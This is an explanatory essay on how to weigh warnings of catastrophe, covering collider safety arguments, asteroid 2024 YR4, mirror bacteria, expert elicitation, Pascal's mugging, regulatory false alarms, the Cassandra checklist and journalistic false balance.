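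The panel committed itself to a test in the case of strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert ordinary nuclei into more of themselves. Ellis and colleagues argued that collisions between heavy nuclei are like a furnace, far too hot for strangelets to form in, and that collisions at the LHC would be at least as hot as those at an earlier American machine. They noted that the first thousand heavy-ion collisions would allow a first check of this model. If the measurements had disagreed with it, they would have cast doubt on the safety argument within days of the first runs.

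### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

Giddings and Mangano did not publish a probability of disaster. In a talk at Oxford, however, Mangano mentioned odds of less than 10^−40, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). Nobody should be that confident, because the chance that some physicist has made a mistake is vastly greater. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this complaint into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then:

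P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

A safety report gives only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe X if the report's argument A is sound. Suppose that probability is one in a billion, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the risk would be 1 in 1,000 if it were. The possibility that the argument is sound contributes about 0.000000001 to the total risk, and the possibility that it is flawed contributes 0.001 × 0.001, or 0.000001. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the figure in the report, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

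Ord and colleagues based their rough flaw rate on how often careful people make mistakes. Journals retract about 6 in every 100,000 biomedical papers, but Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model in which the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1–2% of the time, even though lives are at stake.

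They also separate errors of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin put the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years using a theory that was inadequate because nobody yet knew of radioactivity. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 understood the physics, but they left the effect of one form of lithium out of their model, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 through a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric ones.

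The safety case for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, the American machine, is a closer precedent. One influential analysis used an argument of about 30 steps to put the risk from strangelets below 2 in a billion per year of operation. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere would be about 0.3%, far larger than the estimated risk. The safety case also had a real gap, which Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2005, when the collider had been running for five years. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

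An obvious objection is that the flaw terms are guesses. The answer is very sensitive to them, as it shows if everything in the worked example stays the same except the risk that remains when the argument fails:

| Risk if the argument is flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | about 2 in a billion |

Ord and colleagues concede that nobody is likely to get accurate values for these terms. They argue that crude estimates are still enough to change how a reader should treat a very small number, and that ignoring the terms amounts to setting them at zero. They also apply the point to their own method. A reader who thinks there is a 90% chance that the method is mistaken, and that the reported one in a billion should stand, still ends up at about one in ten million.

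That is a good answer to anyone who quotes 10^−40, but it is less useful for deciding what to do about the collider. Ord and colleagues supposed, for illustration, that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from a machine that could kill 6.5 billion people. The probability of disaster would then have to stay below about 1.5 in ten million. If the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster if it was flawed would have to be under 0.15%, and they thought it too bold to assume this without further argument. They concluded that the CERN review should not be the final word on the collider's safety.

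But a flaw in a safety argument doesn't show that there is a danger. When Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the earlier argument, they still put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year, lower than the estimate for strangelets. Even if the argument about white dwarfs were mistaken, black holes would be a danger only if the theory of Hawking radiation were also wrong and gravity behaved in a way that most physicists consider unlikely. The dispute remains because people can judge differently how reassuring this is. The LHC has collided protons since 2009 without a catastrophe, but that doesn't settle the dispute, because there would almost certainly have been no catastrophe even if the risk were one in a million.

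Some readers worried that the formula would make even trivial actions look dangerous, since nobody can show that dropping a pencil is perfectly safe. Ord and colleagues answer that no plausible mechanism connects pencils to the end of the world, so dropping the pencil is no likelier to cause a disaster than holding on to it. Without such a mechanism, the possibility of error gives no more reason to fear an action than to fear not taking it.

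The formula also suggests supporting a doubtful safety argument with a second one that doesn't share its assumptions, which reduces the chance that both fail, as the layers in the black-hole case do. Ord and colleagues recommend having other people repeat the calculations. They also recommend setting a "red" team to argue for the danger against a "blue" team that tries to assess it objectively, with each criticising the other over several rounds.

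### Asteroids and the odds that rose

Astronomers who proposed searching for dangerous asteroids in the 1980s and early 1990s met what they called the "giggle factor", because officials, journalists and some colleagues tended to find the subject funny. Nobody seriously doubted that asteroids could hit the Earth, since craters showed that they had. But no one alive had seen a large impact, and most people knew the idea from films.

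In July 1994, astronomers watched more than twenty fragments of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter, leaving dark scars, some about as wide as the Earth. The event hardly changed the best estimate of the risk to Earth, but it made the subject much harder to ridicule. In 1998 NASA set out to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across within ten years, and the surveys reached that goal a little late. Each asteroid they catalogued replaced part of a statistical estimate of the risk with an orbit that anyone with the data could check.

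The asteroid 2024 YR4, which no longer threatens the Earth, shows how such a check works. A NASA-funded survey telescope in Chile discovered it in late 2024. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues) puts its width at about 60 metres, large enough to devastate a city but far too small to end a civilisation. On 27 January 2025 its estimated chance of hitting the Earth in December 2032 passed 1%. Two days later the International Asteroid Warning Network sent its first formal warning to the United Nations' space office, under a protocol more than a decade old, according to Space Daily's *On January 27, 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% impact-probability threshold* (2026). NASA's estimate had reached 3.1% by mid-February, Smithsonian Magazine reported, but it then fell sharply.

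The estimated chance of an impact usually rises and then collapses as measurements improve, which can look like scientists changing their minds. Suppose, to simplify, that the asteroid could cross the Earth's path anywhere along a line 1.27 million kilometres long, with the Earth somewhere on it. The Earth is about 12,700 kilometres wide, so the chance of a hit is 1%. Better observations shorten the line to 410,000 kilometres. If the Earth is still on it, the chance is now 3.1%, although nothing has happened to the asteroid. Once the line shortens a little more and no longer includes the Earth, the chance drops to practically zero.

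If astronomers' figures are right, about one in every 32 asteroids whose estimated chance of impact reaches 3.1% will hit the Earth. ScienceAlert describes a similar case, the asteroid Apophis, which astronomers gave a slight chance of striking the Earth after its discovery in 2004 and later ruled out as a threat. With enough such cases, anyone could check whether the percentages match how often asteroids hit.

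Observations up to spring 2025 still left a 4.3% chance that 2024 YR4 would strike the Moon on 22 December 2032. By then the asteroid was too faint for any telescope except the James Webb Space Telescope, which observed it on 18 and 26 February 2026. According to NASA (2026), the asteroid will miss the Moon by about 21,200 kilometres and poses no significant risk to the Earth for the next century.

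More such scares are likely. AAS Nova's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Won't Hit the Moon, New JWST Observations Show* (2026) predicts that two new facilities, the Rubin Observatory and the Near-Earth Object Surveyor, will discover hundreds of thousands of near-Earth objects. A few of them will probably seem to have an alarming chance of impact for a week or two. Accurate warnings of a 3% chance will usually be followed by no impact, so a series of alarms that come to nothing doesn't show that astronomers always exaggerate, though some people may take it that way.

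### Mirror-image bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things come in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, and life on Earth mostly uses only one. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely of the opposite forms, including its proteins and DNA. None exists. In December 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life*, a paper in *Science* by Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, warned that nobody should make one.

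Immune systems recognise and break down microbes largely with molecules shaped to bind to other molecules. These fit mirror-image molecules poorly, so mirror bacteria might escape many of the immune defences of people, other animals and plants. Two of the 38 scientists behind the warning later wrote in Think Global Health that such organisms could be possible within 10 to 30 years, and that some of the signatories had spent years working towards the technology. People who argue against their own research programme are at least not trying to raise money for it, which is a reason to listen to them but doesn't show whether they are right.

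Scientists have no equivalent of the cosmic-ray argument for mirror bacteria, because biologists know of none in nature and so can't observe how the world has coped with them. Their absence offers little reassurance. Evolution works by small changes and could hardly flip every molecule in a cell at once, so mirror bacteria may be absent because evolution couldn't produce them, regardless of how well they would do once made. It would also be unwise to build one to test the risk.

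Biologists can still test parts of the chain. They can expose immune cells to mirror-image proteins, for example, or work out whether a mirror bacterium could find enough food, given that many ordinary nutrients have the wrong handedness for it. A critic could seriously weaken the warning by showing that such an organism would starve. The signatories made this easier by publishing a technical report on feasibility and risks alongside the article. *Planetary Protection & Biosafety*, a notice on an astrobiology site, mentions planned meetings to scrutinise the findings, including one at the National University of Singapore.

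Governments have begun to act without waiting for much more evidence. On 20 July 2026 the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) barred federal funding for work that makes biological agents more dangerous, including, under a footnote, the creation of mirror organisms. Researchers who fail to recognise and report such work can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. But the policy has large gaps. Stopping privately funded research would require further legislation, according to another footnote, and purely computational design of new organisms mostly remains allowed. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue their detailed rules.

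As of September 2026, no government had banned mirror life research by law, and scientists disagreed about whether to ban it yet, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网) in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). In *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, Ireland (2026) quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass as saying that "pretty much everyone agrees" about not creating mirror life. Chemists also make individual mirror molecules, which can't reproduce and could lead to better medicines. A scientist can therefore agree with Glass that nobody should build a mirror bacterium and still object to a ban that covers too much of the earlier research.

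*A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Glickstein and colleagues, November 2026), a RAND primer for officials, gives the same range of 10 to 30 years. This may be an independent estimate or a repeat of the original, which matters when counting how many experts agree.

### Asking experts for a number

A range like "10 to 30 years" is expert judgment, because there are no past cases of mirror bacteria to extrapolate from. Expert elicitation is a more disciplined way of collecting such judgments. The organiser first words the question so that nobody can argue later about whether the event happened, using a phrase such as "a self-replicating mirror cell in any laboratory by 2045" rather than "dangerous mirror life". Each expert answers privately, giving a range as well as a best guess, so that the most eminent expert doesn't sway the others. The experts then exchange reasons and may revise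 their answers before the organiser combines them. In the mathematician Roger Cooke's version, they also answer test questions whose answers the organiser knows, and those who do well get more weight.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends the use of such material by comparison with the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against launching it. The engineers had no large statistical trials to support their warning. The paper argues that decision-makers have to work with contested, imprecise probabilities whenever doing nothing is one of the choices. That seems right, but a probability isn't more reliable because decision-makers have to use it.

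Even the method of combining experts' estimates can decide the result. Suppose five experts put the chance of some disaster at 1 in a million, 1 in 100,000, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. The average is about 2%, almost all of it due to the last expert. The median is 0.01%, about 200 times lower. Both are valid summaries, so a campaigner on either side could pick the more convenient one.

Test questions help less with rare catastrophes than with ordinary forecasts. A few dozen questions can be enough to check an expert's 30% forecasts, but checking forecasts of 1 in 10,000 would take many thousands of resolved cases, which no expert will ever have. The choice of panel also matters, because people who think a danger is real are more likely to spend their careers studying it. Surveys of AI researchers have the same problem. In the example, finding out why one expert said 1 in 10 would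 be more useful than arguing over the right average. That expert may have noticed a mechanism the other four missed, or may have understood the question differently.

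## What each kind of mistake costs

The right response to a possible catastrophe depends on how much harm a mistake would do, as well as on how likely the catastrophe is. A 1% chance that a reactor is leaking justifies a great deal of trouble, though the same chance that a restaurant is closed wouldn't justify a phone call. Wrongly dismissing a claim rarely does the same amount of harm as wrongly accepting it.

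### Scoring a filter like a medical test

A filter for alarming claims can reject sound claims or pass unsound ones, just as a medical test can miss sick patients or alarm healthy people. Suppose 1,000 such claims reach a newsroom and 20 are sound, meaning that the evidence available at the time justifies taking them seriously. If the newsroom's filter passes 80% of the sound claims and 5% of the unsound ones, it passes 16 sound claims and 49 unsound ones, so about 25% of the 65 claims that get through are sound. Of the 935 claims it rejects, 4 are sound (about 0.4%).

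Most of the claims that pass are baseless because unsound claims outnumbered sound ones by 49 to 1 at the start. Errors among the rejected claims are much harder to notice. An editor who investigates 100 rejected claims at random has about a 64% chance of finding no sound warnings, and might well conclude that the filter never rejects any, although it has rejected one sound warning in five.

A stricter filter passes fewer unsound claims but misses more sound ones. A filter that passed 50% of the sound claims and 1% of the unsound ones would let through about 20 claims, half of them sound, and miss 10 sound ones. One that passed 95% of the sound claims and 20% of the unsound ones would miss only one sound claim, but it would leave the newsroom with 215 claims to deal with, 196 of them unsound.

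The figure of 20 in 1,000 is invented, and the real one would be as hard to measure as the share of conspiracy theories that are true. The National Academies' *Understanding and Addressing Misinformation About Science* (2025) describes the same difficulty for misinformation in general. The share of passing claims that are sound depends heavily on this figure. If 100 of the 1,000 claims were sound instead of 20, the same filter would pass 125, and 64% of those would be sound.

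### When a claim merits a look

Let p be the chance that a claim is sound, C_false the cost of a needless look and C_miss the cost of a missed danger. Ignoring the claim has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Looking into it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, if a look always catches a real danger in time. Looking is therefore the better choice when p × C_miss is larger than (1 − p) × C_false, which rearranges to:

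p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss and a needless look are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, and even the claims that passed the filter don't merit a look. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%, and the rejected claims, at 0.4%, are well above it. Checking all 935 would mean 931 needless looks, but it would prevent four misses, which together are as bad as 4,000 needless looks. The rejected claims are worth checking whenever a miss is more than about 233 times as bad as a needless look.

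An editor can ask a volcanologist to spend an hour checking a claim without endorsing it, even if the editor thinks it is 99.6% likely to be baseless.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that looking always averts a real danger. If looking averts only one real danger in ten, the threshold rises to about 1%, and the rejected pile falls below it. The National Academies raise further problems in discussing an older analysis of this kind, which sorted chemicals into carcinogens and harmless substances: real substances differ in how dangerous they are, regulators have limited resources, and removing one hazard can create another.

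The person who pays to investigate a claim also gets only a small part of the benefit. *False Cascades and the Cost of Truth* (Cheredina and Lukyanov, 2025) models people who judge a claim one after another, see what earlier people did, and can pay to verify it. Investigators find proof only if the claim is true, so someone who pays to check a baseless claim finds nothing. The model has a cutoff for when investigating is worthwhile, and a mistaken consensus can last or correct itself depending on conditions.

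### Pascal's mugging

The threshold falls towards zero as C_miss rises, so anyone can push a claim past the threshold by describing a bigger disaster. If a crank's claim that a new paint will kill ten people is ignored, the crank can say that it will kill everyone, and the claim then qualifies for investigation under the formula.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, named this problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), a blog post about a stranger who threatens to kill an astronomical number of people unless the victim pays. Yudkowsky had no satisfactory solution and invited philosophers to find one. *Pascal's mugging* (2009), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, retells the story as a dialogue in which the mugger has forgotten his gun and offers a deal instead. He says he has magic powers and will give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for the contents of his wallet,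 which are worth one happy day. Pascal puts the chance that this is true at one in 10 quadrillion, so the expected return is 100 happy days. Because he is committed to maximising expected happiness, he hands over his wallet.

One reply is that larger promises deserve less belief. Pascal applies this at first, giving the mugger a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming back with ten times the money and a much lower chance of coming back with 2,000 times. The mugger can exploit him once he agrees to a single probability for any promise, however large. To be safe, Pascal would have to lower the probability at least as fast as the promise grows. If a claim with ten times the stakes seems only half as likely, exaggerating still multiplies its expected value by five.

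Treating a claim as less likely because its stakes are high makes sense for bare assertions, since a liar can easily exaggerate the stakes, but not when the stakes come from evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's word. Astronomers can measure the size of an asteroid, for example, and it would be wrongful dismissal to lower the estimated chance of impact merely because the impact would be terrible.

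Balfour exploits this gap in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021), where a mugger in a pub asks for a pint. The mugger appeals to plausible facts about the long-term future and to the tiny but real chance that an everyday action affects it. The reply about the dropped pencil works here too, since nothing suggests that buying the pint would help the future more than refusing would.

Many warnings of catastrophe don't involve such tiny probabilities. The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* compares working on these risks with voting, which few people would call a mugging. One voter is very unlikely to decide an election, but nobody doubts that the election will take place. Similarly, one researcher may be very unlikely to prevent a pandemic that is itself quite likely.

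A further reply is to match the response to the evidence, since each response has its own C_false and so its own threshold. In this illustration, a miss costs 1,000 times as much as a quick look:

| Response | Cost if needless | Merited above |
|---|---|---|
| Quick look | 1 | 0.1% |
| Funded study | 20 | 2% |
| Stockpile of a remedy | 200 | 17% |
| Ban | 1,000 | 50% |

On these numbers, a claim with a 25% chance of being sound justifies a stockpile but not a ban, and one from the rejected pile justifies only a quick look. Needless action can do far more harm than anything in the table, as it did when governments went to war over weapons that Iraq did not have. According to Garber's (2017) review of their book *Warnings*, former US national security officials Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy grade responses in a similar way, from surveillance and hedging to mitigation and prevention. They also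 warn against responses too small for the threat, such as only studying it further.

Grading doesn't stop a mugger who keeps raising the stakes, because large enough stakes push every threshold in the table towards zero. But it puts the easiest steps first, and a quick look at the paint should give some evidence about whether it is poisonous.

Limits on attention are harder for the mugger to get around, because inflating the stakes works best on someone who has heard only one such story. Suppose cranks add 10,000 baseless claims to the original 1,000. The filter now passes 565 claims, of which 16 are sound, or about 3%. Of the 10,435 claims it rejects, 4 are sound, or about 0.04%, which is below the threshold even when a miss is 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary look. If the newsroom has time for only 100 looks, each look at a baseless claim also displaces one that might have found something,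 so C_false is higher than the hours alone would make it.

### How common are false alarms?

The best-known attempt to count regulators' false alarms is Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a 2013 chapter for the European Environment Agency. They collected 88 cases that somebody had described as over-regulation or a baseless scare. A case counted as a false alarm if regulators had acted on a suspected risk and later evidence showed with "high confidence" (at least 67%) that the risk did not exist. Only four cases met both conditions.

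| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Still undecided | 32 | Mobile phones and cancer |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Trade-off between two risks | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu, 1976 |

Most of the 88 cases came from a few books by critics of regulation, so they are a sample of complaints about regulators, and the four false alarms among them don't show how often warnings turn out to be false. Estimating that rate would require a sample of all warnings, or of all regulations, whether or not anyone complained about them. The low count still weakens the critics' case, because their lists should have been full of false alarms.

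The definition also keeps the number of false alarms low. The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism was a false alarm in the ordinary sense, and it led frightened parents in Britain to stop vaccinating their children, but it isn't counted because no regulator restricted the vaccine. Without the undecided cases, there are four false alarms and 28 real risks, so one in eight of the decided cases was a false alarm.

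Researchers also disagree about which risks were real. The count first appeared in Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, argued that they called uncertain risks real on weak grounds, for example by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values, which would hide false alarms. The list of real risks does include the flavouring monosodium glutamate alongside global warming. Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might sort the cases differently, but stand by the finding that genuine false alarms are few. A sample like this can't support their further conclusion that fear of false alarms is "misplaced".

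The swine flu case shows how hard it is to call even a clear false alarm a mistake. In January 1976 a new strain of flu, similar to the one behind the 1918–19 pandemic, infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one of them died. As far as scientists knew, no new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. The pandemic never came, but about 40 million people had been vaccinated when officials suspended the programme over reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease. By mid-December 107 cases had been reported, including six deaths.

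The programme and the lawsuits that followed cost roughly $224 million, while the 1968 flu pandemic had killed 33,000 people in the United States and cost the country $3.9 billion. Counting only the money, the formula gives a threshold of about 5% if vaccination would have prevented the whole loss, or about 10% if it would have prevented half. Given what scientists believed about new strains, Ford's advisers could reasonably have put the chance of a pandemic above that. Hansen and Tickner also think it far from obvious that the decision was wrong. But one member of the vaccine advisory committee suggested the cheaper option of making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer. The minutes record no real discussion of the idea. According to some accounts, the director of the Center for Disease Control and a few others rejected it during a break because distributing the vaccine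 would take too long.

Allan Mazur chose cases in a way less likely to favour one answer. He took 31 public warnings about technology and health from 1948 to 1971 from a list that another researcher, Edward Lawless, had drawn up in the 1970s. With decades of hindsight, he judged 18 of them valid and 13 mistaken, according to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book. That is a false alarm rate of 42%, but it covers only warnings that had already become public controversies, not claims that editors rejected.

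Mazur also found early signs that separated valid warnings from invalid ones. Warnings were more often valid when they came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution rather than from a government agent or an advocacy group, and when few other health scares were in the news. The amount of hype made no difference. Rachel Carson's warning about the pesticide DDT had neither sign, since she wrote as a journalist and a citizen at a time when people still remembered other scares. With only 31 cases, the signs are useful for little more than estimating the odds that a warning is valid.

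### Clarke and Eddy's criteria

Clarke and Eddy went looking for such signs in disasters that somebody had predicted. They call an accurate but ignored warner a Cassandra, after the prophetess of Greek myth whom nobody believed, and want to tell Cassandras from Chicken Littles, who announce that the sky is falling. Their book *Warnings* (2017) has a checklist of 24 factors, the "Cassandra Coefficient", which they leave to an analyst's judgment instead of turning into a formula. Clarke explained its four headings in a Big Think video:

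- The warner should be a recognised expert who relies on data, has typically never predicted a disaster before, and feels personally responsible for raising the alarm. Many are anxious and abrasive.
- The decision-makers often have other plans, lack the training to follow the argument, or can't say whose job it is to respond.
- The issue may be complex, enormous, or unlike anything that has happened before.
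- The critics may dispute the data, or they may dismiss the warning without engaging with it. Some are in the pay of an industry.

Of these factors, only expertise, data and the quality of the criticism bear on whether a warning is true. Clarke adds another good test in MIT News' *Why we should welcome warnings*, where he says that sound warners give their data to other experts and ask them to prove it wrong. But a confused chain of command makes officials likely to ignore a warning whether or not it is true. Shelf Awareness' *Warnings* (2017) describes the coefficient as a measure of the risk that a warning goes unheeded, but Clarke also uses it for the separate question of how likely the warning is to be right.

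Confusing Cassandras with cranks is risky because many of the reasons people ignore Cassandras also apply to cranks. Cranks are often abrasive, their claims are often outlandish, and experts often dismiss them out of hand. An analyst who counted these things in a warning's favour would treat rejection as evidence of truth, much as the phrenologist George Combe did when he compared himself to Galileo.

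Clarke and Eddy also built the checklist from cases in which the warner was right, such as the accountant who told regulators that Bernard Madoff's investment fund was a fraud. Eddy told the podcast host James Altucher that everybody in the book who was right was a proven technical expert. That gives the share of correct warners who are experts, but an official needs to know the share of expert warners who are correct. *Talking points* (Boettiger, 2012) calls this the prosecutor's fallacy and finds it in research that looks for warning signals in records of past collapses.

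Suppose, in the earlier example, that experts with data make 90% of the 20 sound claims and 30% of the 980 unsound ones. They would then make 18 sound claims and 294 unsound ones, so fewer than 6% of their claims would be sound, even though they make 90% of the sound ones. That is still almost three times the starting rate of 2%, so expertise is a useful sign, but nobody could learn the 30% figure from a book about people who were right. A reader made a similar point in a comment on *Cultivating Cassandras*, Clarke's own article about the project in The Pennsylvania Gazette. Someone who predicted an economic slump in every major city would be right about a few of them and would deserve no credit for it.

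Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2018) informally tests the checklist. The blogger, a professional stock picker, rated the Madoff case high for the warner, moderate for the decision-makers, and low for both the warning and the critics. This gave a somewhat low priority to a correct warning that Clarke and Eddy had used to build the checklist. The blogger also began assessing several other warnings, including al-Qaeda's plans in the 1990s and the dangers of dihydrogen monoxide, a joke name for water, and rated each a firm "maybe". One reader's scoring is weak evidence, and Clarke and Eddy might have scored the cases differently. But if the result depends this much on who fills in the checklist, two officials could reach opposite decisions about the same warning.

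A better test would score warnings before anyone knows the outcome. The book partly does this by applying the checklist to seven dangers that were still ahead in 2017, including pandemics, asteroid impacts and AI. A severe pandemic arrived within three years, but so many experts had predicted one that the checklist deserves little credit. Clarke has said that the sea could rise by 6 to 9 metres by 2050 or 2075, which is far above the consensus estimate and will be easy to check.

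Clarke and Eddy want the White House to set up a National Warning Office to look for dangers that no other agency is handling. Bayesian Investor thought this cheap enough to be worth trying, but saw little reason to expect much from it. Such an office could at least collect the missing data if its staff scored every warning when it arrived and kept the scores even for warnings they rejected. They could check their scores against events within a few years for frauds and floods, but might have to wait many thousands of years for supervolcanoes.

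## How journalists choose sources and labels

Suppose an engineer tells a newspaper that a dam above a city has a 2% chance of failing within a year, and that the ministry responsible is hiding this. An editor has to decide whether the engineer is an expert, find someone who can confirm the story, choose how much space to give people who disagree, and write a headline. The editor may have only a day to do all this and probably knows little about dams.

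### Experts and second sources

Job titles are a rough guide to expertise. A professor who has never seen the dam may know less about it than a junior inspector who has measured the cracks. Journalists learn more by asking where the 2% figure comes from and whether other dam engineers can look at the data.

Under the *Accuracy* section of the BBC's 2025 editorial guidelines, journalists should use first-hand sources where they can, check that documents are authentic, and be reluctant to rely on a single source. They should also avoid unfounded speculation and normally attribute any claim they can't corroborate.

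A second source helps only if it is independent of the first. If two engineers know about cracks only from the same inspection report, the editor still has only one source for the cracks. The BBC's *Sourcing Text and Pictures*, an older set of instructions, required two independent sources as a basic rule but allowed exceptions, such as an Associated Press report of a White House statement. That exception makes sense if the story is that the White House made the statement, but the AP report doesn't help to establish that the statement is true.

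A second engineer can confirm that the cracks exist and repeat the calculation behind the 2% estimate, and a second official can confirm that the ministry received the report, even though nobody can witness a dam failure that hasn't happened.

### False balance

A reporter who can't tell which side is right can quote both and let the reader decide. This is often fair in politics, but on a scientific question it can produce false balance, which means giving two positions equal weight when the evidence for them is unequal.

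Boykoff and Boykoff (2004), in *Balance as bias*, measured this in American coverage of global warming. They sampled 636 news stories that four leading newspapers published between 1988 and 2002, leaving out opinion pieces. Of these, 340 dealt with whether people were contributing to the warming:

| How the story treated the cause of warming | Share of stories |
|---|---|
| Roughly equal attention to human and purely natural causes | 53% |
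| Both sides, with the emphasis on a human contribution | 35% |
| Both sides, with the emphasis on doubt | 6% |
| Only the case for a human contribution | 6% |

In 1988 and 1989, the coverage didn't differ significantly from the scientific consensus as Boykoff and Boykoff defined it, but it did in every year from 1990 to 2002. The choice of sources may be part of the reason. According to ScienceBlog's summary of the research, government officials overtook scientists as the most cited source in 1989 and 1990, and many of those officials called for more research before any mandatory action.

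The figure of 53% probably overstates the problem in the early years, because the consensus was still forming. In 1990 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body, concluded that the warming observed so far could be largely natural and that scientists would probably need at least another decade to detect the human effect unequivocally. It did not report a "discernible" human influence until 1995. A story that gave natural and human causes equal space was therefore much easier to defend in 1990 than in 2001.

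Boykoff and Boykoff also counted how often stories balanced different views on what to do about global warming, and treated that balance as bias. Inkstain's *Boykoff revisited* (2008), a blog post, accepts that false balance was a problem in reporting of the science but objects that this second measure confuses scientific findings with judgments about what ought to be done. The objection is a good one, because climatologists can establish that emissions warm the planet, but whether a government should tax them also depends on costs and on what voters want. A reporter covering that question has good reason to quote several sides.

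Many researchers went on citing the 2004 study as evidence about current coverage long after it was out of date. *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat* (McAllister, Daly and colleagues, 2021), co-written by one of the original authors, repeated the analysis with 17 newspapers in five English-speaking countries from 2005 to 2019. Of 2,662 relevant articles, 2,397 (90%) reflected the consensus that people are the main cause of climate change, 150 (6%) were balanced in the 2004 study's sense, and 113 (4%) denied or played down the human role. In the New York Times and the Washington Post, which were in both studies, 7% and 4% of articles were balanced.

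Newspapers varied widely around the average. About 97% of relevant articles in the Toronto Star reflected the consensus, compared with 71% in Canada's National Post. The lowest yearly share was 82% in 2010, soon after hackers published climate scientists' emails and opponents presented them as proof of misconduct.

McAllister and colleagues also set a fairly low standard for accuracy. One article they give as an example of accurate coverage reports a senator's plans for an emissions bill and seems to take human-caused warming for granted without explaining it. Their categories cover only the cause of the warming, so an article that attributed it to people but wildly exaggerated the consequences could still count as accurate. The study is good evidence that false balance about the cause has become rare in these newspapers, but it can't show whether they describe the danger correctly.

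Broadcasters were slower to change. In August 2017 Nigel Lawson, a former chancellor who chaired a climate-sceptic lobby group, made false claims about the climate in an interview on the BBC radio programme *Today*. Ofcom, the broadcasting regulator, ruled the following April that the programme hadn't challenged him enough. *BBC issues internal guidance on how to report climate change* (Hickman, 2018), published on the website Carbon Brief, revealed that the BBC had sent its journalists formal guidance on the subject in September 2018, apparently for the first time.

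In its note *Climate Change*, the BBC tells journalists they don't need a "denier" to balance a report, just as they don't need someone to dispute the score of last Saturday's football match. They can still interview one occasionally if the interviewer knows enough to challenge the claims. They can also include sceptics in debates about policy or about how fast and how severe the changes will be.

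The same distinction applies to the dam. If several inspectors have measured the cracks, the editor needn't look for someone to deny that they exist. But an engineer who has studied the same data and puts the risk at 0.1% belongs in the story, because the size of the risk is still in dispute.

The BBC's note also warns journalists against exaggeration. It advises them to distinguish between saying that climate change makes floods more likely and saying that it caused a particular flood, and to be careful with speculative death tolls. But the note may itself have overstated a risk by saying that most climate scientists think warming could become irreversible at 2°C. Ed Hawkins, a climate scientist who reviewed the note for Hickman, did not agree that there was a consensus on this.

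The principle has since entered the BBC's general rules. Under *Impartiality*, another section of its 2025 guidelines, journalists should avoid "false equivalence" and can give less prominence to minority views or views with weaker evidence. *Section Five* of Ofcom's code, which binds British broadcasters, similarly requires "due weight" rather than equal weight. The BBC also moved its section on impartiality ahead of the one on accuracy to mark impartiality as the top priority, according to Broadcast's *Corporation places much-debated topic ahead of accuracy in refreshed guidelines*.

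Due weight is a better standard than equal weight, but reporters have to know something about the evidence to apply it, and many quote both sides because they don't. The standard is hardest to apply to new dangers. A correct warning often begins as a minority view, and an editor who gives minority views little space will tend to give the warning little space too.

### When a denial ends the story

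An editor can make the opposite mistake by treating an official denial as enough to settle the question. A reporter asks the ministry about the dam, a spokesperson says it is perfectly safe, and the editor drops the story or runs it under the headline "Ministry rejects dam scare".

The ministry's denial is weak evidence that the dam is sound if the ministry would probably deny a real fault too. Suppose the editor thinks there is a 20% chance of a serious fault. If the ministry would certainly deny a fault that didn't exist, and would deny a real one 95% of the time, its denial lowers the chance only to about 19%. Suppose instead that an independent inspector, who would miss a real fault 20% of the time and correctly clear a sound dam 95% of the time, finds nothing. The chance then falls from 20% to 5%. A reporter who gives the two statements equal weight therefore creates another kind of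 false balance.

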